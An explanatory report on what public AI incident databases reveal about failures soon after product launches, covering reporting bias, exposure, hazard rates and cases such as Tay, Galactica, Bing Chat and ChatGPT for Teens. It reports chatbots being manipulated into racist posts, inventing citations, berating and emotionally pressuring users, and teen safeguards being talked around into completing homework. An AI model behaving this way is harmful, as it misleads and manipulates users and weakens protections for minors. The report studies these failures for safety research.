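# What public incident records show about AI failures shortly after product launches

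## What counts as a launch failure, and why its timing is hard to read

On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that turned views of real places into AI-generated pictures. Google switched it off the next day, after researchers warned that the tool made it easy to produce convincing fake satellite images, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

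Quick reversals of this kind have become familiar enough to look like a pattern. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) groups the Google Earth tool with an Instagram photo tool that had lasted a week. Such cases could mean that AI products fail more often just after release, or only that people notice failures more at that time. If new products do more harm per use, a company can protect users by releasing slowly and fixing early faults before most people start using the product. But if failures continue at the same rate for months after the press has moved on, two careful weeks at launch do nothing for people using the product in week twenty, and the company needs a way to find failures that doesn't depend on news coverage.

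### Terms and dates

An incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it, though *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the most detailed working rules. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For a near miss, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

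Those rules normally exclude a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, failures that stay within testing, and outages that did no documented damage, however many users complained. Yet a widely shared screenshot of an absurd answer can badly embarrass a company in the first week after launch, and may be reason enough to pull a feature. A launch failure here therefore means any failure that becomes public within days or weeks of launch, whether or not a database lists it.

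Launch is the day a product, feature or model becomes available to its intended public, not to a limited trial group. An update is a change to a product already in use, such as a new model version or new instructions. People easily confuse the two because products keep their names when the systems behind them change. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. A chatbot that launched three years ago may fail three days after switching to a new model, and the failure may come from that model.

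Companies can respond to a failure with mitigation, rollback or withdrawal. Mitigation is a partial repair that leaves the feature running, such as a filter on certain requests. Rollback returns users to an earlier version, and withdrawal switches a feature off, temporarily or permanently. Companies do not always use these terms this way. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) quotes a statement from Google that it was "rolling back" the Google Earth tool, but the button disappeared altogether, which makes it a withdrawal.

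Four dates describe the course of a case:

- the launch
- the first public report, meaning the earliest post, article or official filing that describes the failure
- the first mitigation
- the rollback or withdrawal, if there was one

The time between launch and first report includes both the time before the failure happened and the time before someone made it public. The time between first report and first mitigation measures how quickly the company responded, as far as outsiders could see. This probably makes some companies look faster than they were, since staff may have known of the problem before anyone reported it publicly. It may also make others look slower, because a company can fix a fault quietly and announce the fix later or never.

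The AI Incident Database dates its entries differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event or, failing that, the day harm first occurred in a longer episode. The next choices are the date of a lawsuit or recall and the date of the first public report, and the last resort is the publication date of the main source. Their list of fields for an incident doesn't include the launch date, so anyone who wants to know how old a product was when it failed has to find that date elsewhere, most often in the company's own announcement. The date is easy to find for Google Earth because Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, told web users that the feature was "available globally today". When access widens over several weeks, choosing a launch date is partly a matter of judgement, and the choice affects every interval measured from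 that date.

### Who keeps the public records

Anyone counting AI incidents will probably start from one of four collections. The Responsible AI Collaborative was set up to run one of them, the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that Sean McGregor began the database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI and was inspired by aviation safety. Members of the public submit a news article or other document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event, adds to a known one or falls outside the rules. One person does much of this work: the database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, against 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from the next named contributor.

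The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now open and independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors select entries by hand, mainly from news and trade media, and also accept public submissions. Because the repository covers controversies as well as incidents, a feature that provokes an outcry before anyone has shown harm fits more easily there than in the AI Incident Database.

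The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the collection of incidents from the news. An expert group it convened develops its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly have followed. The models then classify each article, and a majority can overturn the group's label. Finally, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model merges duplicates. The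 system processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of incidents and hazards it identifies. Outsiders cannot yet submit cases directly, but the OECD is working on a form for that.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Arcola AI built and runs the language-model pipeline that assigns each incident a cause, a type of risk and a severity, based on the database's reports. The pipeline also classifies incidents by timing, and it places only 2% before deployment. The database excludes test failures by rule, so this figure is not evidence that testing catches little. Nor is it evidence that trouble comes soon after release, because "after deployment" includes any time from the first day to years later.

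Adding the collections together would not give a total either, because the same event can appear in more than one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 entries from three of them: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. Much of the gap in size is probably due to method, since the OECD's daily machine search of the world's news will find more than a small team of editors can.

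All of these records depend heavily on published accounts. The AI Incident Database counts all articles about one failure as a single incident, so press attention affects whether a failure gets an entry but not how many times it is counted. In the OECD's monitor, press attention may also inflate the count, because the monitor is liable to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event.

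### One count, three quantities

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often harm follows per unit of use, and how likely anyone is to observe and report it. The relation is a simple product:

*recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability*

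Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, such as conversations, searches or miles driven. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure reaches a public record.

Suppose people use a new feature 10 million times a week and it fails once in every million uses, or 10 times a week. In the launch week, journalists and curious users are watching closely, and 20% of the failures reach a public record. By week 20 interest has faded, and only 2% do. Recorded failures therefore fall tenfold, from 2 in the launch week to an average of 0.2 a week by week 20, or one every five weeks, even though the product has not changed.

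Two quite different histories would leave exactly the same record.

| | Uses per week | Failures per million uses | Failures | Share reported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week | 10 million | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Week 20, attention fades | 10 million | 1 | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Week 20, product improves | 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Week 20, users leave | 1 million | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

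A researcher who has only the last column cannot tell these apart. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask users of their database not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. Aviation has the same difficulty after decades of practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA cautions against using its voluntary safety reports to infer a total frequency or a stable trend.

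Mengesha and colleagues observe that for most kinds of AI harm, data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, either do not exist or are not public. They rank the evidence from direct measurement, such as vehicle crash filings, through estimates combined from partial sources, to expert judgement. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

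Their other remedy is to compare two periods. If reporters catch 5% of failures in both years, the 5% cancels out, and a rise in the count reflects greater exposure or a higher failure rate. This is sensible for annual trends in a settled field, but it helps much less with launches. The method requires a roughly constant reporting probability, and the suspicion is that launches change it.

The product also counts each record as one failure, but records in real databases don't always correspond to single failures. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The 2025 entries represented so many cases because a few were composite accounts covering large numbers of users.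 Three others reported safety tests.

The statement that AI products fail at launch can mean three things. It can mean that more failures happen soon after launch, a claim about the number of people affected, which depends on how much people use the product as well as on the product itself. It can mean that the failure rate is higher soon after launch, so that a given conversation or search is riskier in week one than in week twenty. Or it can mean that failures attract more attention soon after launch, which is about journalists and users and would be true even if the product's quality never changed.

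The number of failures can rise while both the failure rate and the number of recorded failures fall. Imagine a feature that has 1 million uses in its first week, with four failures per million, and grows to 10 million uses by week 20, when the rate is down to one per million. Failures have risen from 4 to 10 a week, although the failure rate has fallen by three quarters. If reporting drops from 20% to 2% as before, recorded failures fall from 0.8 to 0.2 a week. Someone reading the record would wrongly conclude that there were fewer failures each week. The record does match the fall in the failure rate, but only because the tenfold growth in use happened to cancel the tenfold drop in reporting.

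### Why engineers expect new products to fail

An older reason to expect early trouble comes from hardware. In a large batch of the same component, the failure rate is often high at first, as units with manufacturing flaws fail. It then settles at a low level and rises again as the remaining units wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after its shape, and they call the high stretch at the start early-life failure.

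The height of that curve is the hazard: the rate at which products that have not yet failed fail for the first time, at a given age. If 100 products launch and 20 fail in the first week, the hazard for that week is 20%. If 8 of the remaining 80 fail in the second week, it is 10%. (The OECD's "hazard", an event that could have led to harm, is an unrelated use of the word.)

The hazard can fall even if no product improves. Suppose that half of 100 new products are fragile, with a 50% chance of failing in any week, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. About 26 fail in the first week. By the fifth week, the hazard is down to about 5% because most of the fragile products have already failed. Calculating the hazard also requires counting the products that never failed, since they belong in the denominator, but incident databases record only failures.

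How far the bathtub curve applies to AI products is uncertain. Software does not wear out, and users of a web feature generally share the same system, so there are no flawed units to weed out within one product. Early failures could instead come from the variety of things people type. Launch may be the first time that millions of strangers use the system, some of them trying to break it, and the company then repairs what they find. If so, the failure rate should fall with age, at least until an update brings in new behaviour. But it could also rise. People who have come to trust a product may use it for more serious work, where the same wrong answer does more damage than it did at launch.

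Heavy use also makes timing hard to read, because the hazard is measured over calendar time while failures depend on use. The feature with 10 million uses a week and one failure per million will almost certainly fail in its launch week. If its failures occur independently and a fifth of them reach a public record, the chance of at least one recorded failure that week is about 86%. A feature with the same failure rate and 10,000 uses a week would take nearly two years, on average, to have its first failure, and far longer to have its first recorded one. So even at a constant failure rate, almost any very popular product will have its first failure within days of release. An early failure in a big launch is weak evidence that new products are riskier per use. Evidence for that would have to show failures per use falling after launch.

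## What the incident databases record about timing

To find out whether failures per use fall after launch, a researcher needs to know how old each product was when it failed, which requires both the launch date and the failure date. The public databases focus mainly on the failure date, and even that is less reliable than it appears.

### Which dates the databases keep

The AI Incident Database records the date of each incident and the publication and retrieval dates of each attached article. Editors can add a note to explain a long gap between an event and its entry, and can attach the company's later response. Atherton and McGregor warn that the dates of the incident, its discovery, its publication and the response may be months or years apart. Researchers can use these dates to calculate the reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in a record, but they also need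 a launch date to calculate the product's age at the time of the incident.

On AIAAIC's public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, contributors enter when the case happened or escalated. If a feature launched in January, gave a harmful answer in March and became a scandal in June, a contributor could truthfully enter March or June. For the OECD's monitor, a language model writes each event's title, summary, type and severity of harm, affected groups and country, among other details. These describe the event but include little about the product's history.

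MIT's tracker classifies incidents by their timing relative to release, but very coarsely. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) lists the underlying scheme's options as pre-deployment, post-deployment and other. MIT reports that the pre-deployment share never exceeded a few percent in any year, so almost every incident falls in a category that does not distinguish the week of launch from five years later.

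For some systems, nobody outside the organization using them could supply the missing start date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm in their decisions.

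The AI Incident Database's order of preference for dates can make a long-running failure appear closer to launch or further from it. For example, a journalist might discover that a chatbot has given dangerous advice since its release ten months earlier. The database may date the incident to launch week if a source documents the early harm. Otherwise, the editors may have to use the date of a lawsuit or an article, which makes the failure appear to have happened ten months after launch.

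The way databases record repeated failures can make failures look concentrated early in a product's life, even if they happened at a steady rate. When a system fails again in much the same way, with similar causes and harm, editors may file the new event as a variant of the known incident instead of creating a new entry. This is reasonable, because a popular chatbot can make the same mistake thousands of times, but it makes a product's first failure of a given kind more likely to get its own entry than its twentieth. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeats, and how to decide when an incident begins and ends, among the field's unsettled problems.

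Three large analyses of the databases did not measure how soon after launch incidents occurred. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents by type of output, harmed party, harm and cause of failure, but not by the age of the product. Mengesha and colleagues compared whole calendar years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It compared the periods before and after three deployments of driverless cars, but did not match individual incidents to the products' launch dates.

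### Rising totals

The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues reviewed it in 2024. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 on 13 October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 around mid-2026. By then the OECD's monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Much of this growth has little to do with products failing. According to MIT, people intentionally caused about half of the recorded incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images also account for around half, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Li and colleagues likewise found that most of their 499 incidents came from the way people used the systems, and that most harmed someone other than the user. If a criminal clones a voice to trick a pensioner, the software may be working as designed, and its launch date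 explains very little about when the crime happened.

Over the same years, the share of incidents that MIT's tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. That share can fall even while the number of such failures rises, so the decline doesn't show that products now fail less. For example, if these failures went from 50 out of 100 incidents to 80 out of 400, their share would drop from 50% to 20%, although there were 30 more of them.

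Raw totals can also rise because the press covers a subject more. When Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for chatbot self-harm cases in the OECD's monitor, limiting it to the United States, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Correcting the counts

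Public-health agencies have a similar problem during an epidemic, when tests come back late and doctors look harder for a disease that is in the news. Abraham and colleagues tried to adapt the agencies' methods to AI incidents, correcting for delay, exposure and media attention.

The correction for delay uses the usual gap between an incident and the reports about it. If only a fifth of a month's incidents normally reach the database within the time that has passed, and the database has two for that month, the best estimate of the total is ten. Without this correction, a study of launches would make a product released two months ago look safer than it is, because its failures have had less time to surface than those of a product released two years ago.

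Abraham and colleagues collected 565 reports of 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The typical delay was probably much shorter, because the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, with a minority of very late reports raising the mean. Each incident had seven or eight reports on average, so some of the late ones were probably follow-up articles about crashes that were already public. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Applying the same correction for reporting delay to all AI products would therefore give badly wrong results for some of them.

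To correct for exposure, the researchers divided driverless-car incidents by the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over the period, but the decline was not statistically significant. The comparison is also rough because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Nobody counts how often people use deepfake tools, so the researchers used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight open-source projects had received on the software-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. Stars measure interest in the tools better than use.

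The correction for attention used Google searches for "deepfake". When searches rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, the expected number of incidents was 1.88 times as high, other things being equal. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero (p = 0.12). A shocking deepfake also makes people search for the word, so correcting for searches may remove some of the real harm along with the effect of publicity.

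For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues did not correct for attention, arguing that bursts of media coverage are short and don't systematically bias reporting. That may be reasonable for a series lasting more than ten years, but it would not be for a study of launches, where a short burst of coverage might mislead.

### A check against mandatory reports

Driverless cars are one of the few areas where the database can be checked against a fuller record. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, even if no journalist covers it. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month in both records into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", based on the level and trend of incidents. They measured how well the two sets of phases matched.

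Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two classifications agree with how often they would agree by luck. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two records were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%:

*kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062*

The database was therefore almost useless for identifying the phase in California's record. The low score is partly due to the method, which put months with no incident in the database into a phase for "no evidenced occurrence". The database had no driverless-car incident in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts (the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74). California had at least one collision every month, so the two records could not agree in those 46 months. In the other 39, they agreed about a third of the time.

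The two records also cover different things. The database's 75 incidents include crashes outside California, cases involving Teslas with a human supervising, and one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, so some of the mismatch has nothing to do with press attention. The monthly counts also barely moved together, and that result doesn't depend on the phases. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers allowed for a two-month delay in press coverage.

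The state's collision record and the AI Incident Database can show different trends. In October 2023 the driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database, however, listed slightly more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was well within what chance could produce, but someone relying on the database could not have told that Cruise had stopped operating.

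The researchers examined 17 events in this way, including Cruise's suspension and three deployments. After one of those deployments, Waymo's driverless launch in San Francisco in March 2022, incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations, also well within chance. None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect. This is very weak evidence that the launches were harmless, because the database averaged only about 0.6 driverless-car incidents a month, or three or four in six months, and even a jump from three to seven could easily be luck. The test also used incidents from the whole industry, so any involving Waymo's new service would have been counted together with everyone else's.

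Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistics alone were not enough and turned to expert judgement. They set aside the Tesla crashes, read the remaining reports and found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival there, and the one in October 2023 that led to Cruise's exit. By their account, this reading identified two of the most important shifts in the state's record. Having someone who knows the industry interpret the database is sensible, but the researchers had also analysed the state's record, so this was not a blind test of what experts could find without it.

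Researchers have inferred when companies arrived from the dates of their first incidents. Using this method to date launches would be circular, because every product would appear to have failed on its first day.

### What has to happen before a failure is recorded

The identity in the previous section uses a single reporting probability. Mengesha and colleagues break it into six filters, and a failure must pass all of them to reach a database. The table's first two columns follow their list, and the third describes how a big consumer launch might affect each filter.

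| Filter | What must happen | In the launch week of a big consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm occurs and someone can notice it | Reviewers and curious users look for faults |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The company has just advertised the feature as AI |
| Recording | Someone makes a record that survives | Users post screenshots |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Journalists are already covering the product |
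| Capture | The database picks up the report | Contributors are reading the same coverage |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Little help, as many early failures are embarrassing but harmless |

Small advantages at each filter multiply. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a launch-week failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a later failure has a 60% chance. The launch-week failure then has about a 53% chance of passing all six, and the later one has just under 5%, so the earlier failure is about eleven times as likely to enter the record. Nobody has measured the real percentages for a product launch.

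Mengesha and colleagues expect events to reach incident databases most easily when they are acute, dramatic, new, obviously caused by AI and harmful to individual English-speaking consumers who can make themselves heard. Their example is an American chatbot that produces a shocking answer, which spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. A failure in the first week of a heavily promoted consumer product is likely to have nearly all of these traits, because the product is new and clearly uses AI. By week twenty, the same answer may no longer be news, even if it is just as harmful.

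The way cases reach the AI Incident Database probably adds to this effect. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of them submit articles they happen to read, though some also set up keyword alerts or search for cases. Contributors are therefore more likely to notice a failure that gets three days of front-page coverage than one that appears only in a court filing. According to the AI Incident Database, its early records came from Google searches in which a research assistant opened relevant links from the first three pages of results. That method also favours widely covered events.

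Even inside companies, detection depends partly on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If fewer people are looking for faults by the twentieth week after launch, the company as well as the press may miss some failures.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually someone replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern. The databases would have no record of the harm, whether most of it happened in the model's first month or its third year. Li and colleagues describe harms that build up without a single triggering event, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. These can take months or years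 to measure, and databases built around single events are unlikely to include them. The failures most likely to be missing are therefore often slow ones, which makes early failures look more typical than they are.

The AI Incident Database's scope filter works against this to some extent, because it normally excludes absurd answers that hurt nobody, and launch week may produce a lot of those. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

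### The launches that went well

Even a complete database of failures would not show how risky launches are, because it would leave out the launches that went well. Suppose a researcher finds 40 products that failed publicly within a month of release. The early failure rate is 50% if companies launched 80 products in the period studied, but 1% if they launched 4,000.

The ages of the failed products don't show whether newer products fail at a higher rate. In a fast-growing industry most products are young, so most failures will happen to young products even if age makes no difference. For example, if the number of products doubles every year and none are withdrawn, half of all products are less than a year old. If products of every age were used equally and failed at the same rate, half of all failures would come from products in their first year. Withdrawals would raise that share, because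 products withdrawn early can't fail when they are older.

To estimate the hazard, meaning the rate of failure at each age among products still available, researchers would need to list products from company announcements and release notes before looking at any incidents. The list would include products that received no coverage, such as many office assistants and shopping tools. For each product, researchers would record the dates of its launch, any wider release, major updates and any withdrawal. They would follow every product for the same length of time, perhaps a year, and search for failures as thoroughly in month eleven as in week one. The calculation would include products that never failed, and would count withdrawn products until the day of their withdrawal.

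The researchers would also need usage figures, which companies rarely publish in enough detail. Searching equally hard for failures in every month would not be enough if the public had stopped posting about them by month eleven. The researchers could also give each product the same test questions every week, which would provide a measure of failure that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. These tests would miss the strange inputs that only turn up among millions of real users, which may be what causes failures at launch.

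### Whether the biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out when comparing periods, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows correctly whether someone is losing weight. This is a good reason not to dismiss incident databases altogether.

But the traits that help a failure pass the six filters, above all novelty and press interest, fade in the weeks after a launch. The search-interest estimate for deepfakes gives a very rough idea of how large the effect could be. If it applied to product launches, a drop of two standard deviations in interest would cut recorded incidents to less than a third of their earlier number, even if the product didn't change. A researcher who saw recorded failures per use fall by two thirds after launch could not rule out that fading interest explained the whole drop. The estimate is shaky and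 comes from a different setting, so it can't be used as a correction factor.

Using longer periods doesn't fix the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect changes within a period, and that it represents a spike followed by a reversal as steady change. A yearly total would hide a launch month with many incidents followed by eleven months with few.

Comparing launches with other launches is more promising. If two chatbots come out a year apart to similar publicity, journalists and users may catch roughly the same share of their early failures. A difference in reported failures between the two launch weeks, adjusted for use, would then be some evidence of whether launches are getting safer. To learn whether launch week is more dangerous than week twenty, researchers would still need records that companies must file even if no outsider notices the incident,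 such as California's collision reports or the medical-device registers that also hold release dates.

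## Chatbots that failed within days and chatbots whose failures surfaced late

Individual cases show the order of events and how the product failed, which incident counts leave out. But they can't supply the usage figures or lists of successful launches that incident databases lack.

The seven cases below come from two searches, one for products with a dated launch and a documented failure soon afterwards, and one for failures that came to light months or years after people had started using a product. Both searches were needed because a list of the best-remembered chatbot failures would contain little except launch-week disasters, which reach the record most easily. Five cases come from the first search and two from the second, but that proportion doesn't show how often products fail early, because it results from the decision to look for both kinds of failure. The list excludes failures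 that followed updates to established products, such as the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

| Product | Launch | First public report | First mitigation | Rollback or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within hours | 24 March, posts deleted | 24 March |
| Galactica (demo) | 15 November 2022 | Within about a day | None known | 17 November |
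| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | About 13 February | 17 February, shorter chats | None |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | 18 or 19 August | None reported by 7 October | None reported by 7 October |
| America.gov | 29 September 2026 | 29 September | Disputed | None reported |
| New York City's business chatbot | October 2023 | 29 March 2024 | About April 2024, stronger warnings | Planned in January 2026 |
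| AI toys | Various | November 2025, for similar toys | Unclear | By 2 December 2026, from Amazon |

### Tay, Galactica and Bing Chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and other messaging services. Users, some of them organised on the forum 4chan, soon got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Anyone could make Tay repeat a sentence by telling it to, which explains some of the worst posts. Others were replies that nobody had dictated. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company never published a full technical account, so it is still unclear how much Tay learned from the abuse and how much it only repeated.

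Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that before launching Tay the company had run user studies with varied groups and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this particular attack. Microsoft also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and Lee described that experience as a success. XiaoIce's record was a poor guide to Tay's first day because a chatbot's failure rate depends partly on who is talking to it, and the number of conversations doesn't show how many were hostile.

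Galactica failed without any organised attack. Meta trained this language model on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and released a public demo that could write encyclopedia articles and literature reviews. Scientists who tried it found invented references, some credited to real researchers, and other users got it to write a confidently worded article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down two days after launch but left the model available to download.

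A language model writes text that is likely to follow from what came before. Scientific prose is very regular, so a model can learn what a citation or an abstract looks like long before it can be relied on for the facts inside one. Meta's offline evaluation, meaning its tests on prepared prompts before release, mostly measured how often the model answered correctly when a question had a right answer. *Galactica* (Taylor et al., 2022) reported that the model recalled 68.2% of a set of equations correctly, against 49.0% for GPT-3. Such scores give little idea of what the model will write when no right answer exists, as with the bears. Meta knew about the weakness, since the demonstration's own website warned that language models invent things and are often confident but wrong. The company seems to have misjudged how people would react to a tool for science that did this.

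Bing Chat's launch is best dated to 7 February 2023, when Microsoft announced it. Microsoft admitted people from a waiting list, which strictly makes it a limited trial, but it advertised the product to everyone, and within about a week people in 169 countries were using it. On about 13 February, a user's screenshots circulated in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told the person correcting it to apologise. Three days later, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

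Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering and copy the user's tone. This fits how such models work, since each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. After an hour of emotional or angry messages, the most likely next message is probably emotional or angry too. Tests using single questions or short exchanges would rarely last long enough to reveal this problem. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, and the worst behaviour largely stopped.

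But the behaviour was already public before the launch. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In November 2022 someone who had used Sydney in a trial complained on Microsoft's support forum that it was rude, and posted exchanges in which it insulted the user and dismissed the idea of reporting it. Microsoft later confirmed to The New York Times that a small trial in India had included some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4.

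The forum post shows that more than two months before the launch, at least one trial had produced the kind of behaviour that later shocked people. One post isn't enough to establish how common the hostility was, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether that user was talking to the same model that the company released in February. This failure passed the first three of the six filters that a failure must pass to reach a database: a user noticed it, blamed the chatbot and wrote it down. The post then sat on the forum until the launch gave journalists a reason to look for it.

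### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's ChatGPT for teenagers is a rare case in which measurements exist from before the launch. The product is a collection of settings, filters and study tools that switches on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised reminders to steer students away from copying finished homework, extra alerts to parents about eating disorders, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence. Access widened gradually, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave 8 September, three weeks after the first users got access, as the expected date for full availability in Australia.

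The first failure became public within about a day. Tangermann (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* that Joshua Nelken-Zitser of Business Insider opened an account for an imaginary 15-year-old and asked for an 800-word essay on *The Crucible*, due the next day. The chatbot refused, though the adult version had not. After a little pushing, it wrote 608 words, and then 776. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nelken-Zitser that the feature was only just rolling out. But the initial refusal suggests that at least some of the new protections were already active on the account, so the rollout is a weak explanation for the failure.

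By then, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, was running a far larger test. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July until the day before the launch, then repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September. The full assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional, and chose 201. The results for hotlines and referrals come from *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* by Fowler (2026), who is affiliated with the institute. The homework figures come from the full assessment.

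| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline, when a prompt called for a crisis resource | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional, same prompts | 68% | 58% |
| Completed the homework, with the tutoring mode off | About 80% | 100% |

ChatGPT improved in other ways after the launch. It more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused explicit sexual roleplay. Its answers were also about half as long, which the institute considers mostly good for a teenager in a crisis, though it may be one reason fewer answers included a phone number. The promised homework reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT then did the homework anyway.

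The new mode may not account for all these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. The second round also added free accounts, while the first had used only paid ones. The comparison shows what a teenager would have encountered in July and in September, but it doesn't establish why the results differed.

The parental alerts are harder to judge. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and described suicidal plans, self-harm or disordered eating for between under five minutes and an hour. No parent's account received an alert in these tests. Longer tests produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after. The first two arrived three hours and three days after the first message about a crisis, while the later two each arrived within an hour of testing on their topics. Four alerts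 are too few to show an improvement, but one of the later two concerned disordered eating, so the category OpenAI had just added worked at least once.

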